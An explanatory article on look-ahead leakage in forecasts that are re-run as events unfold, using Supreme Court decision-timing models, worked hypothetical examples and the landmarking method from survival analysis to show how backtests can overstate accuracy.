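# Avoiding look-ahead leakage when a forecast is re-run as an event unfolds

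## What is look-ahead leakage in a forecast that is re-run?

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a forecast uses information from after the time of the forecast. The later information can enter through an input, through the data used to train the model, or through the choice of model. People in finance usually call this look-ahead bias. In machine learning, it is one kind of data leakage, in which a model gets information during development or testing that it would not have in real use. Look-ahead leakage arises mostly when people test a forecasting method on old records, because those records contain both the outcome and the events that led up to it.

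Many forecasts are run more than once before the outcome is known. A hospital updates a patient's risk score during the stay, and an epidemiologist revises a projection as new counts come in. Re-running a forecast makes leakage easier because an input such as "days in hospital so far" has a different correct value for each run, and a file of finished cases often contains only the last value.

### One case, three forecasts

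In a hypothetical US Supreme Court case, lawyers present their arguments on day 0. On days 30, 60 and 120, a forecaster estimates the probability that the Court will reverse the lower court's judgment. The Court rules in a related case on day 50. On day 75 it orders the parties to file further briefs, which they do by day 95. It reverses the lower court's judgment on day 170.

| Forecast on | What the forecaster can know | What still lies ahead |
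|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | The first briefs, the lower court's ruling, the transcript of the argument; no decision after 30 days | The related ruling, the order for further briefs, the outcome |
| Day 60 | The same, plus the related ruling; no decision after 60 days | The order for further briefs, the outcome |
| Day 120 | The same, plus the order and the further briefs; no decision after 120 days | The outcome |

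Each of the three days is a *forecast time*, the moment when someone runs the forecast or, in a test on past data, simulates running it. The middle column describes the *information set*, which is everything a forecaster could have known and used at that moment. It includes the time elapsed since the argument, which one model of Supreme Court decisions takes as an input. None of the three information sets includes the final duration of 170 days, although it is easy to look up in a spreadsheet of decided cases.

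Between day 30 and day 60, the forecaster can *re-run* the forecast, which means putting updated inputs into the same fitted model. The forecaster can also *re-estimate* the model by fitting it again on data that include newly known outcomes, such as the related ruling on day 50.

Once the case is over, someone may want to know how good the day-30 forecast would have been. A *backtest* recreates forecasts for past dates whose outcomes are already known. In *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, Fonseca (2026) calls a backtest "a claim about a decision that was never made". The claim is meaningful only if each recreated decision uses only the information available at the time.

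### The rule

A forecast made at time *t* may depend only on the information set at *t*. Write *I*(*t*) for that set, and write the forecast as

*p*(*t*) = *f*( *x*(*t*); *θ* ),

where *x*(*t*) stands for the inputs, *θ* for the fitted parameters (the numbers that the model learned from earlier cases) and *f* for the type of model that the forecaster chose. The rule requires that all three come from *I*(*t*) alone. Re-running on day 60 changes *x* and leaves the rest as it was; re-estimating changes *θ* as well, and then the outcomes in the training data must also have been available by day 60.

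Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) state the rule for inputs in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, where they forecast every week whether a student will pass an online course. Every record *r* about a student has a time stamp *τ*(*r*). At cutoff *t*, the admissible records are those with *τ*(*r*) ≤ *t*, and the inputs must be a fixed function of only those records. To forecast on day 14, the analyst must delete every click, submission and grade after day 14 from every table before counting clicks or joining tables. If the analyst totals each student's clicks over the whole course and filters by date afterwards, the total looks like a day-14 input but includes clicks from later weeks. Lê and colleagues also exclude later records from preprocessing and model selection.

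Leakage through the parameters *θ* is easier to overlook. Suppose a backtest of the day-30 forecast correctly cuts off all inputs at day 30 but uses a model fitted on the whole archive, including cases the Court decided years later. *θ* then carries information from those later decisions into the forecast. To avoid this, *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026), a study of forecasting with pretrained models, uses yearly versions of a model whose training data end no later than the forecast time. Preprocessing can also leak future information, for example when an input is rescaled using an average taken over all years. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for finding leakage, warns about preprocessing that relies on future observations.

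Leakage is hardest to prevent in the choice of model. An analyst who tries twenty models on the cases of 2015 to 2025 and keeps the best one has not recreated a forecast made in 2016, because nobody in 2016 could have chosen the model that way. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), a list from the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, treats such hindsight as a gray area, because analysts rightly want to use all they know about a subject but the test results may then be too optimistic. That seems a fair description of practice, but the formal rule allows no exceptions. If the choice depended on later outcomes, the backtest does not show what a forecaster would have achieved at the time.

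Fonseca offers a single test for all three parts. Two histories can agree in everything up to day 30 and differ only afterwards, with the Court reversing on day 170 in one and affirming on day 90 in the other. A procedure without look-ahead leakage must give the same day-30 forecast in both. The idea comes from computer security, where "non-interference" means that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs. Here, the future is the secret input. The test also covers leaks that no single column contains, such as the one in a backtest on shares that includes only the companies that survived.

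### Legitimate inputs and the ban on time machines

Much of this thinking goes back to a 2011 conference paper by Kaufman and colleagues and its longer journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012). They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) that the modeler should not legitimately have. An input is *legitimate* for a given target if the person who will use the forecast can observe it to infer that target. When the target lies in the future, this rules out "time machines", meaning inputs from a time later than the forecast.

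Kaufman and colleagues propose enforcing the ban in two stages. First, whoever collects the data tags every observation to show when it can legitimately be used. For forecasts, a time stamp is enough. The second stage, which they call learn-predict separation, applies when the modeler builds examples. Each target gets only the observations whose tags make them legitimate for it, and the training examples exclude anything that would be illegitimate for the test targets. In the imaginary case, the order for further briefs is stamped "day 75", so it can be used in the day-120 forecast but not in the day-30 or day-60 forecasts. A model tested on the day-60 forecast also must not have been trained on the order.

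Whether an input is legitimate depends on whether it was available when the forecast was made, not on whether it causes the outcome. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report by some of the same researchers, says that an association can be legitimate without being causal, provided that it is legitimately useful for prediction. It also gives a time-based version of the rule, in which the modeler observes the inputs at one time, the outcome follows later, and the modeler must not update the inputs after observing them.

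They add that this simple-looking requirement is often hard to meet in databases that people constantly update, a problem they had faced themselves. IBM researchers wanted to predict which companies would buy IBM products after the end of 2006. Adding text from the companies' websites helped a good deal, but the researchers could get only the then-current versions of the sites. Some pages named IBM products such as WebSphere because the company had already bought them. The researchers deleted the obvious words by hand and admitted that subtler leaks might remain.

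### Three dates for one value

A single time stamp would not have prevented leakage in the website data, because a value can have three dates: when the thing it describes happened, when someone published the value, and when someone last changed it.

Suppose the related case from day 50 is added to a legal database on day 80 and classified as liberal, and the editors change the classification to conservative on day 200. On day 60, the forecaster could read the ruling but had no classification for it. On day 120, the classification was "liberal". A backtest that filters today's file by ruling date will insert "conservative" into both forecasts, although that value was not available on either day.

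Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, found the same three dates in the weather-based forecasts that electricity traders in Great Britain use. Archives label each forecast run with its issue time, which is when the underlying weather model starts. For the 06:00 UTC run of GFS, an American weather model, the median delays that Alfalah measured mean that traders can first obtain the run at about 09:36 and its values stop changing at about 11:13. One of the daily auctions closes at 09:50 British clock time, which is 09:50 UTC in winter and 08:50 UTC in summer. A researcher who asks the archive for "the latest run issued before the auction closed" therefore gets a run that traders already had in winter but not in summer. Over nearly five years of data, this query returned a GFS run that had not yet been published when the auction closed on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. Even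 in winter, the archived values may differ from those that traders saw, because the run was still changing at 09:50.

The correct input is the value as it stood at the forecast time, so some fields keep dated versions of their datasets, called vintages. Where nobody kept the old versions, Alfalah recommends the cautious substitute of using a value only if its last change also came before the forecast time. This can exclude information that people had at the time. Web pages pose the same problem for AI systems that search the internet to make forecasts. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that checks a page's publication date, its last update and the dates of events in the text, because one date cannot describe a page whose content changes.

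### Two scores, and two kinds of sample

The effect of a leak can be measured by scoring the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If the forecaster gave reversal a probability of 0.6 on day 30 and the Court reversed, that forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

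*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well forecasts rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If two reversed cases had forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4, and two affirmed cases had 0.6 and 0.3, the reversed case has the higher forecast in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75 but would worsen the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.28.

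A model's measured accuracy also depends on which cases the analyst scores. *In-sample* results come from data the analyst used to fit or choose the model, while *out-of-sample* results come from data used for neither. In-sample results tend to look too good because a flexible model can reproduce chance patterns in the cases it learned from. Analysts usually guard against self-deception by testing out of sample, but this does not protect against a leak in both the training and test data.

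### Why live use exposes what a backtest hides

A 2008 contest run by INFORMS, a society for operations research, shows how this happens. Entrants had to find the hospital records of patients who had caught pneumonia. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records, so a patient with no other condition had an empty list of diagnoses. An empty list therefore indicated pneumonia in both the training and the test data. Rosset and colleagues, who won, reached an AUROC of 0.88 and estimated that the leak alone would give 0.84. The runner-up's entire model scored 0.83. When the winners left out the variable they had built to exploit the leak, they still got 0.88, and they concluded that their automatic method for constructing inputs had probably picked up the leak anyway. A modeller could have exploited it in the same way without noticing. A hospital could not use such a model, because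 the signal depends on deleting a diagnosis that doctors have already made.

In live use, the later information is absent. On day 30, a pending case has no decision date to put in the table, and an electricity trader cannot download a run that nobody has published. A model that relied on such values in training now gets a blank or an older value, and its accuracy drops. Engineers call this mismatch training–serving skew, and it produces no error message. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, summarizes Kaufman and colleagues as saying that leakage typically brings excellent results offline and silent failure in production.

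Leakage can make a forecast look much better than it is. Lê and colleagues ran their student forecasts on 32,593 enrolments, once with strict cutoffs and once with deliberate leaks. On day 7, one model reached an AUROC of 0.715 with the strict cutoff and 0.967 with later records included. Adding only the later assessment records was enough to reach 0.962. The best strict forecast on day 56 reached 0.860, so the leaky forecast after one week looked better than a strict one after eight. Even the strict forecasts satisfy only part of the formal rule, because the researchers split students into training and test groups at random, not by date. A model tested on one course run could therefore have learned from students in a later run.

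A leak can make a backtest look better or worse. When Alfalah compared the wrongly selected electricity inputs with those that traders actually had, the apparent gain in accuracy ranged from −9% to +24%, depending on the variable, the weather model, the auction and the season. An analyst therefore cannot correct for a leak by subtracting a standard amount, and a disappointing backtest does not prove that the data are free of leaks.

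Live use also reveals leakage slowly. In the imaginary case, the first evidence arrives on day 170, and one ruling is not enough to tell whether a poor forecast came from leakage or chance. A forecaster would need many decided cases, and by then people may have relied on the forecasts for a year or more.

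## Is the time elapsed since oral argument information from the future?

The number of days since oral argument is known while a case is pending, so a forecast can use it without leakage. The risk comes from the decided cases used to train and test a model, because their records contain the final time from argument to decision, which nobody knew while those cases were pending.

### The model and its defence

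*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) describes a model that predicts each justice's vote in each case. A vote can be to reverse the lower court's judgment, to affirm it, or "other", which includes recusals and unusual dispositions. A case counts as a reversal if the votes to reverse outnumber the votes to affirm. The test covered 1816 to 2015, and the predictions for each yearly term came from a model fitted only on earlier terms. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes, roughly three to six percentage points better than a simple baseline. It correctly identified 83% of the cases that did not end in reversal and 50% of those that did.

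The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as "was the delay longer than 90 days?", and bases its prediction for a case on the past cases in the same group.

Most of the inputs come from the Supreme Court Database, in which legal experts have coded more than two centuries of the Court's decisions. These inputs describe the parties, the legal issue, the court below and the direction of its ruling, the Court's reason for taking the case, and the month of argument. Katz and colleagues add each justice's record, such as how often the justice has voted to reverse or has dissented, and how far the justice's usual position lies from the lower court's ruling. They also add three inputs about timing: whether the Court heard argument, whether it heard the case again,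 and how much time passed between the argument and the decision. After they split the categories into yes-or-no columns, the table has 1,501 in total.

They included the delay because they had noticed that fast decisions tend to be unanimous. In each of the three terms before they wrote, nearly all of the ten fastest decisions were 9–0.

They also anticipated the objection that the delay "may seem at first to include future or out-of-sample knowledge". They answer that a live forecaster would use a counter. When the Court announces that it will hear argument in a case, the forecaster sets the delay to zero. After the argument, the forecaster increases the delay at regular intervals and re-runs the model for every undecided case, so the prediction may change before the case is decided. In the hypothetical case from the previous section, the delay would be set to 30, 60 and 120 at the three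 forecast times.

Katz and colleagues require every input to their model to be "knowable prior to the date of decision". They contrast it with a model that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo published in 2011, which requires some of the justices' votes in a case to predict the others. The Court publishes the votes together with the decision, so nobody could run that model on a pending case, whether on day 30 or day 169. It may still be useful for studying how closely the justices' votes depend on one another.

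### Why a pending case differs from a decided one

The defence is right about the live input. It does not deal with the past cases, where the delay column holds something else.

Write *T* for the final duration of a case and *t* for the number of days that have elapsed since the argument. For a decided case, the database contains *T*. A model fitted on such cases therefore estimates

P( outcome | *T* = *t* ),

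the probability of an outcome among cases that the Court decided exactly *t* days after argument. On day *t* of a pending case, the forecaster knows only that the decision has not come yet, and so needs

P( outcome | *T* > *t* ).

The second probability is an average of the first over all the later days on which the Court might decide:

P( outcome | *T* > *t* ) = Σ P( outcome | *T* = *s* ) × P( *T* = *s* | *T* > *t* ), summed over all *s* > *t*.

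The sum starts after day *t*, so it excludes the fitted model's figure for day *t*. If unanimity becomes less common the longer cases take, every term in the average is lower than that figure, and the model will overestimate the chance of a unanimous decision.

In live use there is no leak, because the counter is public and the durations of the earlier cases were already public when the researchers fitted the model. But the model was fitted to final durations, so entering the days elapsed so far produces a forecast for a case decided that day, not for one still pending. In a backtest there is a leak, because the test cases also come from the database, which includes their final durations. Such a backtest fails Fonseca's test with two histories because it enters 90 into the model for one history and 170 for the other, and can then produce two different "day-30" forecasts from identical information.

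### A hundred imaginary cases

Suppose a court hears 100 cases and the forecast's only input is the delay. The court decides 30 cases on day 60, 24 of them unanimously; 40 on day 120, 16 of them unanimously; and 30 on day 200, 6 of them unanimously. In all, 46 of the 100 decisions are unanimous.

A model fitted on these records gives an 80% chance of a unanimous decision for a delay of 60 days, 40% for 120 days and 20% for 200 days. A decision tree would typically split halfway between these delays, at 90 and 160 days. The table compares the model's predictions with the actual share of unanimous decisions among the cases still pending.

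| Forecast on | Cases still pending | Share that will be unanimous | Model's probability when given the elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 100 | 46% | 80% |
| Day 60, after that day's decisions | 70 | 31% (22 of 70) | 80% |
| Day 100 | 70 | 31% | 40% |
| Day 130 | 30 | 20% (6 of 30) | 40% |
| Day 170 | 30 | 20% | 20% |

The error is largest early on, when a forecast would be most useful. It disappears by day 170 because every case still pending then is decided on day 200.

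In a backtest that uses each case's final duration, the model predicts a unanimous decision for the 30 fast cases and is right 24 times. It predicts a divided decision for the other 70 and is right 48 times, so its overall accuracy is 72%.

Nobody could have achieved the backtest's 72% accuracy on day 30. A forecaster using only what was known then can't tell the 100 cases apart, so they predict a divided decision for all of them and are right 54% of the time. If someone used the model on day 30 in the way Katz and colleagues describe, the counter would be at 30 for every case, and the model would predict a unanimous decision each time and be right 46% of the time.

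The Brier score follows the same pattern. It is 0.19 for the backtest, 0.25 for the honest forecast of 46%, and 0.36 for the model with its counter at 30, which is worse than always answering 50%.

The model of Katz and colleagues has many other inputs, so the delay column matters far less there than in the invented example, where it is the only column. The example's numbers illustrate how the error works but don't measure its size in the real model.

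### Could the backtest stand for the last forecast before the decision?

The backtest could be read more generously as a record of each forecast's final run. If someone re-runs a forecast every morning, the counter is at *T* on the morning of the decision, so the final run uses an input that was available at the time.

The input is legitimate on that reading, but the selection of runs isn't. On the morning of day 60 in the example, all 100 cases are still pending, the counter is at 60 for each, and the model predicts 100 unanimous decisions. Later that day the court decides 30 of the cases, and the predictions for 24 of them turn out to be right. The backtest keeps these 30 runs but drops the predictions made that same morning for the other 70 cases, of which only 22 were right.

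If every run on the three decision mornings counts, the model makes 200 predictions (100, then 70, then 30) and gets 118 right, or 59%. A forecaster who used only the shares among pending cases would predict a divided decision each time and get 126 right, or 63%. The model's earlier advantage over this forecaster came entirely from scoring each case on a day that nobody could have identified in advance.

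The day of a Supreme Court ruling is usually unknown until the ruling appears, because the Court does not announce which rulings are coming. Vladeck writes in *The Timing of Rulings in Argued Cases* that the Court's internal norms make it hard to be confident about which decisions will come when, except in highly unusual circumstances or at the very end of June. So even on the morning of a decision, a forecaster knows that the case has waited *t* days but not that *T* = *t*. The end of June is an exception for the same reason as the last row of the table. The Court almost always finishes its argued cases before the summer recess, so few possible decision days remain by then.

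Katz and colleagues report one prediction for each vote and each case, with no breakdown by how long the case had been waiting. A reader therefore can't tell from the 70.2% how well the model does a month after argument.

### The delay in the 2015 code

The structure of such a test is easier to see in an earlier version of the model, which used only the part of the database that begins in 1946. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, a notebook from October 2015, contains that version's code and results. The code loads the finished database and builds the inputs once, for all 77,342 votes. It then goes through the terms from 1951 to 2014 one at a time, fits the forest on the earlier terms and predicts the votes of the current one.

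The careful separation by term keeps the votes of later terms out of the training data, but it does not address the delay. Each vote has one row with one value in the "decision_delay" column, so it gets a single prediction. The loop never resets the delay to its value on day 30 or updates it as a case waits. A live forecaster could do the re-runs that Katz and colleagues describe in their defence, but the backtest in this notebook does not imitate them.

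The notebook also ranks the 1,365 input columns by importance, a score for how much the splits on each column help to sort the training cases. The delay ranks first, with a score of 0.032. The next column has 0.027, and the average would be about 0.0007.

The ranking is weak evidence of leakage. Importance scores of this kind are biased towards columns with many different values, because a tree has more places to split them. A delay in days can take hundreds of values, whereas most of the other columns are yes-or-no, and a single fact such as the legal issue is spread over many of them.

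*Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* also reports a version with "extremely randomized trees", which choose their split points partly at random. In that version, the delay drops out of the top ten features, and the model predicts 65.5% of votes correctly, compared with 65.4% for the ordinary forest. Both models had the delay available, so the comparison does not show what would happen without it.

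Measuring the leak would require running the same model on the same cases three times, once with the final delay between argument and decision, once with the time elapsed at a chosen forecast time, and once without the delay column. Katz and colleagues report no such comparison, so their headline accuracy contains a leak of unknown size if one reads it as the accuracy of a forecast made well before the decision. The leak may well be small, because a quick decision suggests that the justices agree but not which side they agree on.

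*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving timing out. Stiglitz trained a language model on briefs, lower-court decisions and argument transcripts from about fifteen years of cases, and made each forecast as of the end of oral argument. For the term that began in October 2024, the model correctly predicted 82% of cases and 74% of votes. Stiglitz notes that earlier models included the time of the decision, which can be "a kind of leakage" depending on what the forecast is for.

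For a single forecast made at the end of argument, any elapsed time above zero is information from the future. But a forecast re-run 60 days after argument can legitimately use the fact that 60 days have passed, and leaving it out would discard information. Its training data must show past cases as they stood on day 60, and the next section explains how to build that data.

### How much waiting reveals

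The fact that a case is still pending is evidence if some kinds of case leave the queue sooner than others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds of unanimity after *t* days = odds at argument × (share of unanimous cases still pending after *t* days) ÷ (share of divided cases still pending after *t* days).

In the example, the odds of a unanimous decision are 46 to 54 at argument. After day 60, 22 of the 46 unanimous cases (48%) and 48 of the 54 divided ones (89%) are still pending. The odds are now 22 to 48, which gives the 31% probability in the table. If both kinds of case were decided at the same rate, the fraction would equal one and the elapsed time would not change the odds.

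The real Court decides some kinds of cases faster than others. In *The Best for Last*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2015) analysed 7,219 cases argued and decided in the terms from 1946 to 2012. The average time from argument to decision was 83.6 days, and the median was 75. They estimated that each dissenting justice was associated with 8.5 more days, and each concurring justice, who agrees with the result but writes or joins a separate opinion, with 7.5 more. Unsigned opinions came 18.6 days sooner than signed ones.

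These effects add up. For a civil liberties case argued in February, their equation predicts 61 days if the decision is unanimous, with no separate opinions and no outside briefs. If the Court splits 5–4, with two concurrences and ten outside briefs, it predicts 116 days.

More recent cases show a similar gap. *The Supreme Court's vanishing fall docket* (Feldman, 2026) covers more than 1,700 argued cases decided since 2000. Unanimous 9–0 decisions took an average of 76.6 days, and 5–4 decisions took 112.7. The Court was unanimous in 56% of the decisions it issued between October and January, compared with 30.6% of those it issued late in the term.

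Decisions do not take steadily longer as disagreement increases. Feldman found the longest averages in cases with a margin of two votes (125.1 days) or four votes (121.6 days), and suggests that unstable coalitions cause the delay. Missing justices may be a simpler part of the explanation. When all nine justices vote, the margin is always odd, so margins of two and four arise only when someone is missing, as in a 5–3 or 6–2 decision. Epstein and colleagues also found that cases with fewer than nine justices took 6.7 days longer, which puzzled them.

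All of these figures describe how long decided cases took, grouped by their votes. They show that the fraction in Bayes' rule is below one for much of the wait, but to calculate its value on day 30 or day 60, a forecaster needs the share of each group still pending on that day. Average durations are not enough, because two groups with the same average can have quite different shares still pending after 60 days.

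The same number of days since argument also means different things at different times of year. Because the Court clears its docket by the summer, it decides cases argued late in the term quickly. With other features held at their averages, Epstein and colleagues put the expected duration at 101 days for a case argued in November, 94 for January and 55 for April. A delay of sixty days is therefore not very informative for a case argued in November, when the Court is still in the middle of its term, but a case argued in mid-April and still undecided sixty days later, in mid-June, is among the last. The model of Katz and colleagues includes the month of argument, so its trees can at least combine the month with the time elapsed.

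What counts as a long delay has also changed over the years. According to Feldman, the average case took 85 to 90 days in the early 2000s and 122.6 days in the 2022–23 term. The Court issued only two decisions between October and January of the 2023–24 term, and one in the same months of the next. A 100-day wait was therefore longer than average in the early 2000s but shorter than average in 2022–23. A forecaster who learned the link between delay and division from the older cases would start to expect a divided Court too soon.

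The wait also depends on who writes the opinion. Among justices with at least 20 majority opinions in Feldman's data, the averages range from 74.4 days for Ruth Bader Ginsburg to 118.5 for Neil Gorsuch. The public normally learns the author's name along with the decision, so a forecaster can't tell whether a long wait reflects a split or a slow writer.

Cases decided late in the term are not necessarily harder to predict. Stiglitz found that in the 2024 term, the model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, against 67% of those decided in March, April and May. Stiglitz attributes this to the many June cases that are controversial but divide the justices along familiar ideological lines, which a model can learn, so a divided decision can be easier to predict than a unanimous one.

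The finding rests on one term with 56 cases, so a handful of different outcomes would change it noticeably. The cases are also grouped by the month of decision, which nobody knew when oral argument ended. A forecaster in March could not have picked out the June cases and trusted those forecasts more, but could have done so by June 1, because nearly every case still pending would be decided that month.

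### The tariff case

In the winter of 2025–26, many people tried to infer from the Court's timing how it would rule on tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. The justices heard argument on November 5, 2025. As the weeks passed without a ruling, analysts at JPMorgan saw each further week of delay as favouring the government, while others thought the timing favoured neither side.

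On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled against the government by 6 votes to 3, holding that the law did not authorize the tariffs.

One ruling can't show whether the analysts' reasoning was sound. Under Bayes' rule, a delay raises the probability of a ruling for the government only if such rulings tend to take longer than rulings against it. Epstein and colleagues and Feldman link long waits to disagreement among the justices, but a divided Court can rule for either side, so the studies of timing do not show that rulings for the government take longer.

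The delay was not unusual either. The High Court Report's podcast episode *How Adam Feldman Predicted the Trump Tariff Cases Ruling* (2026) gives the time from argument to decision as 107 days. That is close to the 101 days that Epstein and colleagues estimated for a case argued in November, and below the 122.6-day average of the 2022–23 term. By mid-February the case had waited about as long as an ordinary case from the same month, so there was little extra delay from which to infer the outcome. Those who saw no signal in the delay therefore had the better argument, and a government win would not have changed that.

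The High Court Report credits Feldman's data with flagging the timing of the ruling in advance, and says the 107 days and the case's six separate opinions "directly predict each other". Work on dissents and concurrences shows that the two are associated across many cases, but the 107 days could not have been used to forecast the number of opinions, because both figures became public at the same moment. In early January, a forecaster knew that about 60 days had passed and could reasonably have raised the probability of a split decision a little. No one outside the Court knew then that the total would be 107 days, but that is now the case's final duration, and a careless backtest will include it in every forecast from the first day on.

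## How should past cases be turned into training data for a forecast made while a case is pending?

Each past case should enter the training data as it stood at each time a forecaster would have run the forecast, together with its eventual outcome. A case that took 170 days then becomes several rows, each a *snapshot* of the case on one forecast day. Medical statisticians call this method *landmarking* and use it because doctors have to reassess a patient's outlook repeatedly while the outcome is still unknown.

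### Landmarking step by step

1. Choose the forecast times *s*, such as days 30, 60 and 120. Statisticians call them landmarks.
2. For each *s*, keep only the cases that were still pending.
3. Freeze every input at the value it had at *s*.
4. Attach the outcome that each case eventually had.
5. Fit a separate model to the snapshots for each *s*, or stack all the snapshots in one table and fit a single model whose effects can vary with *s*.

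The hypothetical case from the first section, in which the Court reversed on day 170, produces three rows:

| Days since argument | Ruling in a related case? | Further briefs ordered? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | No | Reversed |
| 60 | Yes | No | Reversed |
| 120 | Yes | Yes | Reversed |

None of them includes the final duration. The analyst needs it in the second step only to see that the case was still pending on each of the three days, which everybody knew at the time.

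In symbols, the second step selects the *risk set*

*R*(*s*) = { *i* : *Tᵢ* > *s* },

where *i* stands for a case and *Tᵢ* for the time when that case ended or dropped out of the records. The name comes from medicine, where the people in the set are still at risk of the event that the doctor wants to predict.

The third step needs a convention for inputs that were not measured exactly at *s*. *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* (Pickett, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) uses the most common one, which is to carry the last value forward. If a patient had blood tests on days 52 and 61, the day-60 snapshot contains the day-52 result, even though day 61 is closer. Lê and colleagues add an automatic check. For each group of inputs, their program saves the latest time stamp among the records it used and stops if that time is after the cutoff.

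Almost any kind of model can be trained on the snapshots. Pickett and colleagues train a new random forest at each landmark, much like a landmarked version of the Supreme Court model would. In their simulations, the forests predicted better than standard regression when the inputs affected survival in complicated ways.

### The hundred cases again

In the previous section, a model fitted on final durations gave each of 100 imaginary cases an 80% chance of a unanimous decision on day 30. Snapshots of the same cases give different estimates:

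| Snapshot | Rows (cases still pending) | Rows that end in a unanimous decision | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 100 | 46 | 46% |
| Day 60, after that day's decisions | 70 | 22 | 31% |
| Day 120, after that day's decisions | 30 | 6 | 20% |

These are the true shares among pending cases, and the analyst gets them by counting. The time column now records how long the case has waited so far, both in training and in live use.

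On day 100, the forecaster can use the day-60 estimate because this court decides no cases between those days. A real court issues decisions throughout the term, so the snapshots must be close enough together that the mix of pending cases changes little between them.

A stacked table must also keep the column for *s*. Without it, the model forecasts 37% on every day, because 74 of the 200 rows are unanimous decisions, and that forecast is wrong on all three days.

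### The landmark hazard

Doctors often want to know whether an event will happen within a set period, such as death within five years. Landmark models for that question usually describe the *hazard*, which is the rate at which the event occurs at time *t* among people who have not yet had it. With slightly different letters, the standard formula in Pickett and colleagues is

*h*( *t* | *s*, *x*, *y*(*s*) ) = *h*₀,ₛ(*t*) × exp( *β*ₛ × *x* + *γ*ₛ × *y*(*s*) ), for *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *s* + *w*.

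This is a Cox model, the usual regression model for survival times, fitted separately at each landmark *s* for a period of length *w*. The inputs *x* are fixed, like a patient's age at the start, while *y*(*s*) is the value at *s* of an input that changes, like a blood test result. The baseline hazard *h*₀,ₛ(*t*) applies to a person whose inputs are all zero, and *β*ₛ and *γ*ₛ measure how strongly the inputs raise or lower the hazard. The subscript *s* marks quantities estimated from the risk set *R*(*s*) alone.

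To get the probability that a patient goes through the period without the event, the analyst adds up the hazard over the period and takes the exponential of minus the total. If the baseline hazard adds up to 0.5 and a patient's inputs double it, the total is 1 and the probability is exp(−1), or 37%.

Someone forecasting a court case usually cares more about which way the decision will go than about when it will come. An ordinary classifier fitted to the snapshot rows predicts the outcome directly. A separate hazard for each kind of decision can be used to predict both the outcome and its timing.

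### Immortal time

Anderson, Cain and Gelber proposed landmarking in 1983 to correct a bias in studies of whether cancer patients whose tumours respond to chemotherapy live longer than those whose tumours don't.

Suppose 100 patients start treatment, and doctors check for a response after six months. By then 40 patients have died. Of the remaining 60, half respond and half do not, and 15 of the 30 patients in each group are still alive after two years, so response makes no difference to survival. But an analyst who sorts the finished records into responders and everyone else will find that 15 of 30 responders survived (50%), compared with 15 of 70 others (21%). The second group's survival rate is lower because it includes the 40 patients who died before doctors checked for a response.

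Responders are "immortal" for the first six months because they had to survive that long to enter the group. Weymann, Krebs and Regier (2024), in *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine*, describe the general form of this bias, in which one group has to stay free of the outcome for a while and the comparison group does not. A landmark at six months removes the bias in the example. The analyst leaves out the 40 early deaths, sorts the survivors by what doctors knew at that point, and finds 50% in both groups.

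Court records can produce the same error. A column recording whether the Court *ever* ordered further briefs reveals on day 30 that some cases will last a long time, because a case decided on day 60 cannot receive such an order on day 75. A day-30 snapshot avoids this by recording "no" for every case that has not yet received an order.

Immortal time bias is well known, but researchers still overlook it. Weymann and colleagues cite a review of studies based on a US national cancer database, in which nearly 40% of the studies at risk of the bias did not adjust for it.

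### From fair comparison to forecasting

*A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* (van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues, 2019) recounts how van Houwelingen turned landmarking into a forecasting method in 2007. Anderson, Cain and Gelber had wanted a fair comparison between groups, while van Houwelingen used a series of landmarks to update a patient's prognosis over time.

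Landmark estimates should be read differently when the purpose is forecasting. In *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, Putter and van Houwelingen (2016) simulated patients for whom a response to treatment had a true effect of 1 on the log hazard. Landmark models at year two estimated the effect at about 0.50 when the response rate was 0.2 a year, and at 0.83 when it was 0.05. The estimates fall below 1 because some patients who have not responded by year two respond later, which makes the two groups more alike. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of response itself would see this as a drawback, but a forecaster needs the smaller estimate because nobody at year two knows who will respond later.

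Van Eekelen and colleagues studied couples with unexplained infertility. A model fitted at the first visit overestimates the chance of pregnancy when a clinic reuses it later, because the couples with the best chances conceive early and leave the group. In Dutch data on 4,999 couples, the average forecast probability of a natural pregnancy within about a year fell from 27% at the start to 7% after 26 menstrual cycles.

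The main difficulty with fitting one model per landmark is the small number of cases left at later landmarks. Only 151 couples remained in the data by the last one. Among the separate models, the estimated effect of each extra year of a woman's age above 33 ranged from clearly negative to slightly positive, and a positive effect makes no medical sense. In simulations with 6,000 couples, the separate models were the worst of all the methods at ranking new couples at nearly every landmark. In the main scenario, however, they looked best after the first landmark when van Eekelen and colleagues tested them on the data used to fit them.

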